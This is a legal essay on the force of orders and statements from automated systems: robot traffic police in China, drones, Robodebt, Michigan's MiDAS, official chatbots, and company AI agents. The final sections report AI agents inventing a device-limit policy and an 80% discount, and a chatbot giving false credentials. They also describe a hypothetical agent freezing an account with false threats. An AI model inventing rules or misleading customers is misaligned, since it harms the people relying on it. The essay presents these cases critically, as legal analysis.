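The smallest legal change would be to treat the robot as a traffic sign. In Britain this might not need a new Act. The Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 defines a traffic sign as an object or device, fixed or portable, of a type that ministers have specified or authorised, and the authorisation can apply section 36 to it. California's definition of a traffic signal is also broad, covering any device that alternately directs traffic to stop and proceed, if a public body has had it put there. China would have to add robots to its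 list of signals. The 2026 draft has a chapter on self-driving cars, but its list still has the same four entries.

A robot with the status of a sign could bind everyone in a lane with its stop gesture, but it could not order one cyclist to go back or send one lorry down a side street. For that, a legislature would have to give the robot something like an officer's power. The drafting looks easy, because Parliament extended section 35 in 2004 by inserting the words "or traffic officer", so that civilian motorway patrols could also direct drivers. Chinese law similarly requires people to follow the directions of staff at railway crossings.

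Section 35, however, depends on traffic officers and crossing staff being people. It does not list good reasons for stopping a car, because it relies on a constable's general duties to rule out bad ones. A statute for robots would have to list the orders a robot may give, name an official who answers for them, and specify whether a driver should follow the robot or the light when they conflict. Under current law, a British driver who went through a red light because a robot waved them on would probably have committed an offence.

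### Robots on duty in Hangzhou and Shenzhen

China has gone furthest in using robots as traffic police. Hangzhou's traffic police began with one robot at the start of December 2025, as New Atlas' *When a robot cop tells you to stop, do you listen?* reported, and deployed 15 on 1 May 2026 around the West Lake tourist area and the main shopping districts. The robots are 1.88 metres tall, move on wheels and wear a police cap and a reflective vest. According to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), they perform eight standard police gestures in time with the traffic lights. They also detect and speak to cyclists who stop over the line or ride without a helmet.

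The newspaper describes a robot asking a "gentleman in black" to reverse behind the stop line, which the rider did at once. The traffic rules already required him to wait there. The robots' gestures add no new duty either, since they match the lights. Legally, then, the robots mostly give information in the form of orders. They would create a new duty only if people had to follow their instructions even when these differed from the lights or the ordinary rules.

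If a rider ignores three reminders, the robot records the apparent violation and sends it to the traffic police's early warning centre, where a human decides what happens next, according to The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. Under the draft law, police must review what a monitoring device has recorded before they can use it as evidence for a penalty, and China's Administrative Penalty Law already contains a similar rule. Stopping over the line is already a violation at the first reminder, but a rider who moves back apparently avoids being reported. Ignoring the robot is not an offence in itself, but it makes a penalty for the original offence more likely.

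English-language reports misleadingly say that the robots issue "warnings". In Chinese traffic law a formal warning is the mildest penalty, and under the draft a cyclist can receive one instead of a fine of 20 to 100 yuan. The Hangzhou police use a different word, *quandao* (roughly "persuading" or "admonishing"), as in Xu (2026), *全国首支机器人交警中队,正式上岗*. *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026), on the city government's website, less carefully describes the robots as a "traffic enforcement team".

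In Shenzhen, a robot in standard police uniform directs vehicles at a busy junction with no human police on site, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026). It whistles at riders without helmets, then gestures at them to correct the problem. The district used it as a "publicity officer" before upgrading it to traffic supervisor in March 2026, according to Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Shenzhen's AI robot traffic police returns* (2026). The robot is more independent without police present, but it has no more legal power. If anything, its position is weaker, because no officer is there whose directions people would have to follow.

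The Shenzhen authorities also plan to use robots in drink-driving checks and in the first stages of handling accidents, where the legal gap would matter more. Nobody has to take a breath test until someone with the power to demand one does, so that demand would be a real instruction. The Chinese draft makes the traffic police department responsible for testing and requires suspects to cooperate. A department might argue that a robot can make the demand on its behalf, but a senior official would have to approve forcing someone to take the test.

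### What the published figures leave out

SUPCON, the manufacturer of the 15 Hangzhou robots, said they had issued more than 170,000 warnings by 20 August. It also claimed that they recognise violations with over 95% accuracy and had helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify these claims, and the Hangzhou police did not respond to its questions (Reuters story carried by CP24, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*). Luo and Li (2026) reported in *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能* that the number of warnings had passed 230,000 by mid-September.

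In late June, People's Daily Online reported that the robots had given more than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service. That is about 43 hours per robot, or about five days at the nine hours a day that Luo and Li report. The total may cover little more than the first week, so it is hard to compare with the later counts.

The Next Web noted in August that nobody had published an independent audit of the robots' accuracy and that the traffic police had not said how many referrals led to penalties. SUPCON's 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the company measured it. If it meant that one warning in twenty was mistaken, the robots would have wrongly warned more than 11,000 people by September. That would do little harm if each person lost a few seconds, but a lot if the same software issued fines.

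The share of reported riders whom officers penalised would show how much the human decision matters. If officers penalised nearly everyone the robots reported, their review might be a formality, whereas if they penalised almost nobody, riders would risk little by ignoring the robots. The claimed 40% fall in violations is also hard to attribute to the robots without figures from similar junctions that had no robots, since the police may have been stricter everywhere that summer.

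The number of robots is growing anyway. By August, traffic police robots were working in more than 20 Chinese cities, according to the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (Zhao and He 2026, *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通*). SUPCON alone expected to have nearly 200 in service by the end of the year, up from about 50. Since an upgrade in September, the Hangzhou robots can turn to face any side of a junction and adjust how long they spend at each post, which makes them a little more like AI agents. The phrases they use to correct people still seem to follow fixed rules.

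### Orders that an officer gives through a machine

Many police machines are not autonomous. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) describes how police in the United States have used robots to search for missing people and to reach barricaded suspects. If an officer sees a man at a window and tells him through the robot's loudspeaker to come out, the order comes from the officer. London's first traffic signal, which stood outside Parliament in 1868, was similar because a constable worked it by hand.

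The deciding factor is whether an officer chose to give a particular order to a particular person. In Hangzhou, the police can monitor the robots from a central platform and send them to other posts, but the robots run without remote control, so monitoring them does not mean that an officer decides each order. The robots also have an emergency function that connects people to the local police, and anything an officer says through it comes from the officer.

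An order given from a distance may not be legally valid. Section 35 does not require a constable to be standing in the road, so a British officer could arguably direct a driver from a control room. California's section 2800 requires a uniform, so an order from a plain-clothes officer at a desk would not satisfy it. In Great Britain a constable must also be in uniform to order pedestrians to stop, although pedestrians could not see the uniform of an officer in a control room. China's rule covers directions given at the scene, so it may not cover those from an officer several kilometres away.

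Drones raise the same questions. Airolit, a Swedish manufacturer, launched a drone loudspeaker in July 2026 that lets operators issue instructions or warnings before anyone reaches the area. *New UAV loudspeaker from Airolit enables operators to act directly* (sUAS News, 2026), which is the company's own publicity, describes people speaking through a drone, not a drone that chooses what to order. If the operator is a police officer with the power to clear the area, people below have the same duty to leave as if the officer were on foot, but the loudspeaker gives a private company's operator no extra power. People on the ground will often be unable to tell whether the operator is from the police or a company, or whether anybody is speaking at all, so it is important that they have some way to check.

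In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, police in Elizabeth, New Jersey, flew drones that played a message from the mayor telling people to stop gathering and go home. A public official had approved the words, but nobody had to look at a particular group before the drone played them. Such a recording works much like a sign. It can tell people about a duty under an emergency order already in force, but if no such order exists, playing the message does not create one.

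### Security robots on private property

Private owners use security robots in places such as car parks and shopping centres. An owner can generally decide who may be there and withdraw permission, and a human guard who asks a visitor to leave does so on the owner's behalf. A robot can do much the same if the owner has authorised it to. Ohio's criminal trespass law, for example, applies to people who refuse to leave after being told to by the owner, the owner's agent or a conspicuous sign. Since a sign is enough, a clear message from the owner's robot probably is too. This gives a shopping centre's robot a firmer legal basis for telling someone to leave than a police robot has for telling a cyclist to move back.

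The right to exclude lets an owner end a visit, but it does not by itself oblige the visitor to show identification, hand over a phone or wait for the police. It also does not apply on the public pavement outside.

Police can use the same machines. In Dublin, Ohio, the police put a Knightscope K5, a wheeled security robot they nicknamed DubBot, on patrol in a public parking garage. They retired it after 10 months with no arrests, citations or police reports, saying that it "did not meet operational needs", according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… cop out* (2026). The robot may have deterred some thefts, which would not appear in those counts, but its main purpose was to be seen and to record footage. The city has returned the garage to human officers, who can order people to stop and arrest them if they have grounds.

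## Tax, benefit and penalty notices produced by software

A cyclist who ignores a robot in Hangzhou owes nothing unless a police officer later imposes a penalty. A tax or benefit notice, however, usually contains a determination, so the debt can become final even if the recipient has not opened the letter. Older software probably still produces most of these notices, but the same law would generally apply to a notice that an AI agent wrote.

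### Why a wrong notice usually binds

Because of the presumption of validity, an official notice can be wrong about the facts or the law and still have legal effect until a court or tribunal sets it aside. In *Smith v East Elloe Rural District Council* (1956), a British landowner claimed that officials had ordered the compulsory purchase of her property in bad faith. Lord Radcliffe said that even an order made in bad faith "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead". She had waited several years to challenge the order, and the law allowed six weeks, so the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, let it stand.

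The main argument for the presumption is that people need to know their legal position. If a tax assessment lost its force whenever the taxpayer disagreed with it, the tax office would have to win a court case before collecting anything from people who objected, many of whom would be mistaken. Other people also rely on official acts. For example, someone may be living in a new house on compulsorily purchased land by the time a court finds the purchase unlawful.

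The argument is weaker for notices that software sends in bulk. If an official has worked through a file, people can reasonably presume that the result is probably right. But a fault in a program may affect every notice it produces. Each notice still has the same legal force as one an official prepared with care, and each recipient has to challenge their own notice separately.

Some legal systems make exceptions for the worst errors. In Germany an unlawful order normally takes effect when the authority notifies the person, but an order with a particularly serious and obvious error is void from the start. Australia's High Court held in *Minister for Immigration v Bhardwaj* (2002) that a decision with a serious enough legal error is no decision at all. These exceptions are of limited use because a person who ignores a notice has to be right about the law, and officials will usually act on the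 notice in the meantime.

Deadlines make the presumption stricter, because a notice is hard to challenge after the deadline, even if it is wrong. A British taxpayer usually has 30 days to appeal against an assessment, and a benefits claimant has a month to ask the department to reconsider, although late requests sometimes succeed. An American who receives a notice of unpaid federal income tax normally has 90 days to go to the Tax Court.

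In many countries people also have to pay before the dispute is over. Americans who miss the 90-day deadline to petition the Tax Court must generally pay the whole tax bill and then sue for a refund, as the Supreme Court held in *Flora v United States* (1960). The Australian Taxation Office may collect a disputed debt while an appeal is pending. British businesses that appeal over value added tax must normally pay the disputed sum first, unless this would cause them hardship. In Germany an objection usually suspends an official order, but not a demand for taxes or public fees.

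Governments defend these rules by arguing that people would otherwise appeal just to delay payment. That is plausible for a company with good lawyers, but it is a poor reason to take money from someone living on benefits, who may be unable to manage without it for the months it takes to win an appeal.

### Stays, and invalidity as a defence

A person can ask a court for a stay, which suspends a decision until the court has ruled on it. American judges consider whether the person is likely to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect others and the public. Losing money is not usually considered irreparable harm, because the government can pay it back. Courts have sometimes made an exception when the person needs the money for food or rent, but the person still has to apply for the stay, often without a lawyer.

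A person can also ignore the rule and argue, if prosecuted, that it was invalid. Peter Boddington did this after smoking on a train where the railway company had banned smoking in every carriage. Magistrates fined him £10. On his appeal, Irvine, Browne-Wilkinson and colleagues (1998), in *Boddington v. British Transport Police*, held that defendants may argue in a criminal court that the byelaw they broke, or an official decision made under it, was unlawful, without first bringing a separate case. Boddington still lost because the ban was lawful. *Collateral challenge defended or no smoke without fine* (1998), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, called the decision a strong affirmation of the right to raise this defence.

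This defence would help few people who receive automated notices. The House of Lords had refused it in *R v Wicks* (1997) to a man who ignored a planning notice, because planning law gave him a way to appeal. Boddington had no such opportunity before he lit his cigarette. Tax and benefit notices are more like the planning notice, since they go to a named person and normally come with a right of appeal. The defence also depends on a prosecution, and a benefits office that can deduct a debt from next month's payment does not need to take anyone to court.

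### From data match to debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, is the best-documented example of a notice turning into a debt with little human involvement. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, wanted to recover overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. The table follows one case as described in the 2023 report of a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the main passages.

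| Stage | What happened | Did an official look at the case? | What happened if the person stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data match | Software compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with what the person had told Centrelink | Normally not | Nothing yet |
| Letter | The department told the person to go online and explain the difference | Normally not | Software used the employer's figure |
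| Calculation | Software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period | Normally not | The result became a debt |
| Demand | The department sent a bill, often with a 10% penalty | Normally not | For people still on benefits, deductions began after 28 days |
| Recovery | The department cut benefits, used debt collectors, and took tax refunds or money in bank accounts | Sometimes, but software generated most orders to banks and the tax office | Recovery continued |

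Before 2015, compliance officers examined the files and could ask employers for details. The new process was designed to involve officials as little as possible. One whistleblower inside Centrelink complained that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that people had already provided. After heavy criticism, the department added a manual check.

The department treated silence as an admission at the second stage, and every later stage relied on that inference. Silence is weak evidence of a debt, because a letter may go to an old address or a person may no longer have payslips from five years ago. The scheme covered earnings as far back as 2010–11, and nobody had told recipients at the time to keep such records. By law, the 10% penalty required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income, but the department also assumed that anyone with an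 averaged debt had done so.

### How averaging created debts

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December. The job ends, and for the next 13 fortnights the student earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under the benefit's (invented) rules, each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight reduces the payment by 50 cents. While on the benefit, the student truthfully reports zero earnings each fortnight and is entitled to every payment.

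The employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have been working while on benefits. The calculation for each of those fortnights is:

- income above the limit: 1,000 − 150 = A$850
- reduction in benefit: 850 × 0.5 = A$425
- apparent entitlement: 500 − 425 = A$75

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is 13 × 425 = A$5,525, and the 10% penalty brings the bill to A$6,077.50, although the student owes nothing. If the employer had reported the right dates for the job, the income would have stayed in the first half of the year and no debt would have appeared. But people often had no way of knowing which dates the employer had given.

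Averaging could also miss real debts. Someone who stays on the same benefit all year, earns nothing one fortnight and A$300 the next, and reports none of it should lose A$75 every second fortnight. But their average income is A$150 a fortnight, exactly the amount a person can earn without losing any benefit, so the software would find no overpayment. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and an expert who reported to the royal commission pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students are unlikely to have them, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

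The government's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that they doubted averaging was consistent with the law, because entitlement depended on what a person actually earned or received each fortnight. A trial of the scheme suggested that 60% of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

### What Robodebt took and what it cost

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, nearly nine in ten. During the class action it admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging, and the court declared that decisions to raise such debts were "not validly made". These people had never legally owed the money, but in practice they had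 to pay it or contest the claim.

Individual appeals did not stop Robodebt. Beach (2026) noted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that people won numerous cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but the government went on using averaging against everyone else. A tribunal that corrects one notice at a time can do little about a fault in the software if the agency accepts each loss without fixing the fault.

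Official oversight also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had misled another department's officials while they prepared the proposal for ministers in 2015. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until late 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

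The first settlement, in 2021, was worth A$112 million on top of refunds. After the royal commission published documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, two claimants sought to reopen it. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation. People from whom the government took money can choose a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence, or claim more by proving their losses. Compensation for psychiatric illness can reach A$50,000. Close relatives of people who died can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and the relatives became ill as a result.

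About 125,000 people had registered, and the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September, parliament passed a bill to protect the payments from some government rules on income and debt recovery (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Payments should start before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The court expected the fixed payments to be finished by February 2027 and the individual claims by July 2028, nine years after the scheme's last months.

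People who answered the letters with payslips or bank statements get nothing if officials then calculated a debt from their real income. Their lawyers could have argued that the unlawful letter made the debt invalid, but in 2021 the court thought this argument would probably fail. A demand with no legal force can therefore lead to a valid debt if the person cooperates and the information shows an overpayment.

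### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to handle unemployment benefits and decide whether claimants had committed fraud. Fraud requires intent, so a discrepancy in someone's income is not enough to prove it. A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit and could owe a penalty of up to four times that sum.

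The process resembled Robodebt. A federal appeals court described the claimants' allegations in *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks, then treated the resulting mismatch as a sign of fraud. It sent a questionnaire to an online account, which many people no longer used, and gave them ten days to reply. If they did not reply, the system found they had committed fraud. People could appeal within 30 days, but those who had not seen the notice often learned of the finding when the state took their wages or tax refund.

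Replying did not always help, and claimants showed judges records they had already sent to the agency that nobody had considered. In July 2014 a judge dismissed a fraud allegation because of the system's "inability to read fact-finding information", GovTech reported. The number of appeals waiting for a hearing passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit covered by FOX 17 (2016), a local television station. A later audit found that the agency also needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, FOX 17 reported.

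The agency then reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or seven in ten, and promised refunds of $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Under the usual rules, the findings would have stood because no one had appealed in time.

According to the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, 85% of about 40,000 findings were wrong when MiDAS decided alone, compared with 44% of about 22,600 when staff took some part. The cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the exact effect of staff involvement, but that involvement clearly did not make the findings reliable.

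Michigan also had a financial reason not to look closely. The state fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public (2016). The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair process. The state agreed that year to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024.

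### Traffic cameras and the owner of the car

Speed and red-light cameras raise a similar problem about evidence, because they usually identify the car but not the driver. Many laws therefore presume that the registered owner was driving, or make the owner pay regardless of who was. The owner can normally escape the fine by naming another driver or proving that the car had been stolen.

Courts have accepted rules that fine a car's owner even when someone else was driving, provided the penalty is small and the owner can respond easily. In *Falk v Netherlands* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights allowed the Netherlands to fine an owner who had not been driving. In *Idris v City of Chicago* (2009), a US appeals court upheld Chicago's $90 fines on owners, partly because the fines encourage people to be careful about who borrows their cars.

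Judges are less willing to make a vehicle's owner prove innocence in criminal cases. In *Tupper v City of St. Louis* (2015), Missouri's highest court struck down a red-light camera law because it made owners prove that they had not been driving. In *Telfner v Austria* (2001), an Austrian court had convicted a man over a road accident largely because he was the main user of his mother's car. The European Court of Human Rights held that this breached the presumption of innocence, since the prosecution had not first made a convincing case against him.

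Britain avoids the presumption in speeding cases by requiring the car's keeper to name the driver. Refusing is a separate offence, not an admission of speeding. Two motorists argued that this forced them to incriminate themselves, but the European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007), noting that people who drive accept certain duties.

A notice can still be wrong after a person has reviewed it. In New South Wales, AI selects photographs that appear to show drivers using phones, and a person checks them before the authorities issue a fine. The reviewer can see whether the driver is holding a phone but generally can't tell whether the driver owns the car.

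The best argument for presuming that the owner drove is that owners usually know who had the car last week, whereas the police don't. That argument fails for Robodebt, because the department could have asked employers for payslips, while recipients had to reconstruct their income from years earlier. Recipients also faced bills for thousands of dollars. A law that lets software presume a fact should take account of who can more easily prove the truth and how much the person loses if the presumption is wrong.

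### When an official chatbot is wrong

A person who trusts a wrong notice pays money they don't owe. Someone who trusts wrong advice from an official chatbot may pay too little, and the government can still demand what the law requires. In most private disputes a person can rely on estoppel, a rule that stops one side from going back on a statement after the other has reasonably acted on it. American courts rarely apply it against the federal government.

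The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947). Two Idaho farmers told a local committee working for the government's crop insurer that they were replanting 400 acres of failed winter wheat with spring wheat. The committee told them the crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it, and the insurer refused to pay because its regulations excluded replanted land. The farmers did not know about the exclusion, but the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. It held that people who deal with the government must find out whether its agents are acting within their authority.

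The court later went further in *Office of Personnel Management v Richmond* (1990). A retired navy welder had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff gave him an out-of-date answer, and he lost six months of payments as a result. The court held that officials' mistakes cannot entitle anyone to public money that Congress has not authorised. A chatbot's mistake would probably have no more effect than a human official's.

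Taxpayers have some protection from penalties, though not from the tax itself. The IRS must cancel a penalty that resulted from its wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and gave accurate information. But the statute refers to advice from "an officer or employee", and a chatbot is neither. Since 2021 the IRS has also accepted that relying in good faith on the frequently asked questions on its website can be a defence against some penalties. It is less clear whether this covers a chatbot's paraphrase of those answers.

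British law is more generous in principle, because the doctrine of legitimate expectation lets a court hold a public body to a promise if breaking it would be an abuse of power. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990), the court required a statement that was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and expected taxpayers to have disclosed all the relevant facts. A public body generally can't be held to a promise that it had no power to make.

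A chatbot conversation would rarely pass this test. The government's position that GOV.UK Chat does not give advice is a considerable qualification. The tester who asked about giving a house to a sister had probably not mentioned what the house had cost or whether anyone lived in it. A person would have a stronger case if the system could see their tax record, gave an answer about it and did not warn them to check that answer. Agencies can avoid such cases by adding a warning to every answer, but this makes the service less useful to people who can't afford an adviser.

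Suing for compensation is also difficult. The passenger in *Moffatt* won because the airline had been careless about what its chatbot told him. The law that allows people to sue the US government for negligence excludes claims for misrepresentation, so an American with a similar complaint about a federal chatbot would probably lose.

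## What a company's AI agent can require of customers and workers

Unlike a tax office, a company has no general power to command the public. It can usually choose whom to deal with and enforce its contracts, but people who have no contract with it can normally ignore its AI agent. Employers are the main exception, because workers agree to follow their orders.

When a company's agent tells a customer to do something, it may be pointing to a duty the customer already has, such as paying an invoice, or making a request the customer can refuse without consequences. Often it is stating a condition of service. The customer is free to refuse, but the company will then withhold or end the service.

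The contract a customer agrees to at sign-up determines most of what a company's agent can require, and the agent can't simply add to it later. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a machine at the entrance to a London car park gave a driver a ticket that referred to conditions displayed inside. One of them excluded liability for injuries, and the driver was badly hurt in an accident there. The English Court of Appeal held that the conditions did not bind him because he had accepted the machine's offer before he could read them. An agent that announces a new fee after a customer has booked is in a similar position, although many contracts let the company change some terms if it gives notice.

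### An agent that freezes an account

Suppose a British payment app holds £600 for a customer. Its AI agent demands a photograph of the customer's passport and three months of statements from another bank within 48 hours, and freezes the account in the meantime. It adds that refusing is a criminal offence and that the company will keep the money if the customer doesn't reply.

The customer may have a duty to give the company accurate information, because most payment contracts require it. But the company's usual remedy for a breach is to close the account, or to sue if it has lost money. Merely declining to send a passport is not a police matter.

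The passport demand is a condition of using the service. Britain's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require payment firms to verify who their customers are, and a firm that can't do so must stop the transactions and end the relationship. This law binds the company, not the customer, who can refuse and go elsewhere, but the company can't drop the demand just because the customer finds it intrusive. The demand for statements from the other bank is harder to justify. The firm may need them if it has reason to check where the money came from, but if the agent asks every customer for them, the demand may only be a request.

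The company needs a separate justification for the freeze, because it owes the customer the £600. One possible justification is suspected money laundering. Staff who suspect it must report it and normally wait for the authorities' consent before they release the money, which can take weeks, and they may commit an offence if they tell the customer why. In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank* (2012), an English court rejected a customer's claim for more than $300 million over delayed payments, because the bank's staff had genuinely suspected money laundering. That defence depends on a person's suspicion, so a company would have more difficulty relying on it if it kept an account frozen for weeks because of a risk score and nobody looked at the case.

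The threats are probably unlawful. A payment firm has no general right to keep the balance of a customer who won't prove their identity, and a contract term that gave it that right would probably be unfair and so not binding on a consumer. Falsely telling customers that refusal is a crime could also breach the rules against misleading and aggressive selling in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

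These remedies are too slow to get the rent paid on time, because the firm normally has 15 working days to answer a complaint about a payment service before the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman, a free service that settles disputes with financial firms. A customer who is sure the message is genuine may do best to send the passport and dispute everything else.

### When an agent's words bind the company

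In law, an agent's actual authority is what its principal has allowed it to do. Its apparent authority is what outsiders may reasonably believe it is allowed to do because of what the principal has said or done. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director hired architects for a property company, although the company had never appointed him to manage it. The other directors knew he was acting as its manager and let him carry on, so the company had to pay the architects.

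The belief that an agent has authority must come from the company's conduct, so the agent's own claims about its powers don't count. A company that puts an agent on its website under the heading "customer service" suggests that the agent can speak for it about orders and refunds, but not that the agent can sell the company's building.

An agent may also have apparent authority to report a decision it could not make itself. In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), a customer knew that the manager of a bank's Manchester office could not approve a loan. The Court of Appeal still held the bank to the manager's letter offering the loan, because customers could expect someone in his position to pass on the head office's approval. Many customers likewise assume that a chatbot doesn't set the refund policy but can tell them what it is.

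Software may not be an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts can reach much the same result more simply by treating what the software tells customers as the company's own words.

Customers have less protection if they know, or should know, that the company didn't mean its AI agent's offer. In 2023 a user persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, but no sensible buyer would think the dealer meant it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post on the website of a Syracuse University law journal, discusses a less clear British example, from an anonymous account posted to a legal advice forum in February 2026. A business's chat assistant had invented an 80% discount, and the customer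 then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The customer could have believed the offer, because shops do sometimes sell old stock at 80% off. English courts will not enforce a bargain if the buyer knew, or must have known, that the seller had made a mistake about the price, so the outcome might depend on whether the customer had simply asked for a discount or had spent an hour talking the assistant into one.

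Apparent authority protects outsiders who rely on what an agent tells them, but it doesn't help a company enforce a rule that its agent made up. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that it kept logging them out when they changed computers. The company's AI support agent told them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, and some users cancelled. No such policy existed, and the company apologised. Users had no duty to obey the rule, but they could hardly have known that. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* points out, an invented policy looks just like a real one when it comes through the company's own support channel.

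### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot concerned wrong information, not an order. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website that day. Air Canada offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could claim the reduced fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider claims after the trip.

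Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and a return ticket for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the case to British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which published its decision as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

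Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from the chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it because he had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

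Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. He put the total price of the tickets at C$1,630.36, but the two fares add up to C$1,640.36, so an arithmetic error seems to have cost Moffatt C$10.

McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) describes the tribunal as enforcing the chatbot's promise, though the legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. Compensation for this usually puts people in the position they would have been in without the false information, and Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. But the tribunal awarded the difference between the full and reduced fares, so in practice Moffatt got roughly what the chatbot had promised.

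*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. Small claims decisions don't bind other courts, and an Air Canada employee, not a lawyer, presented the airline's case. The airline also relied on the terms of its contract without giving the tribunal a copy. A company with a clear contract clause and a well-prepared case might do better, although consumer law limits how far it can disclaim its own statements.

### Courts since *Moffatt*

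A German court considered a similar argument in much more detail. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, is run by two doctors. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and gave the doctors two specialist titles that don't exist. A consumer association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

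The company argued that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and no human had decided what it would answer. The judges accepted that nobody had decided on the individual answers, but found that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a word filter. The company also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The judges replied that many people trust a machine more than a person, and that the company was unlikely to have used a chatbot its customers distrusted. They ordered the company to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

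This is the opposite of the result in *Pintarich*, where the tax office was not bound by its own letter because no official had made the decision stated in it. The legal questions differed, since the Australian court was considering whether a decision had been made under a statute and the German court whether advertising was misleading. Even so, a business in Hamm has more reason to check what its software writes than the tax office had.

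The Hamm court allowed a further appeal and did not decide what happens if a user provokes a false answer with leading questions. Two weeks later, a Munich court also treated AI output as the operator's own content and held a search engine operator directly liable for false claims about businesses in its AI-generated summaries (LG München I, 2026).

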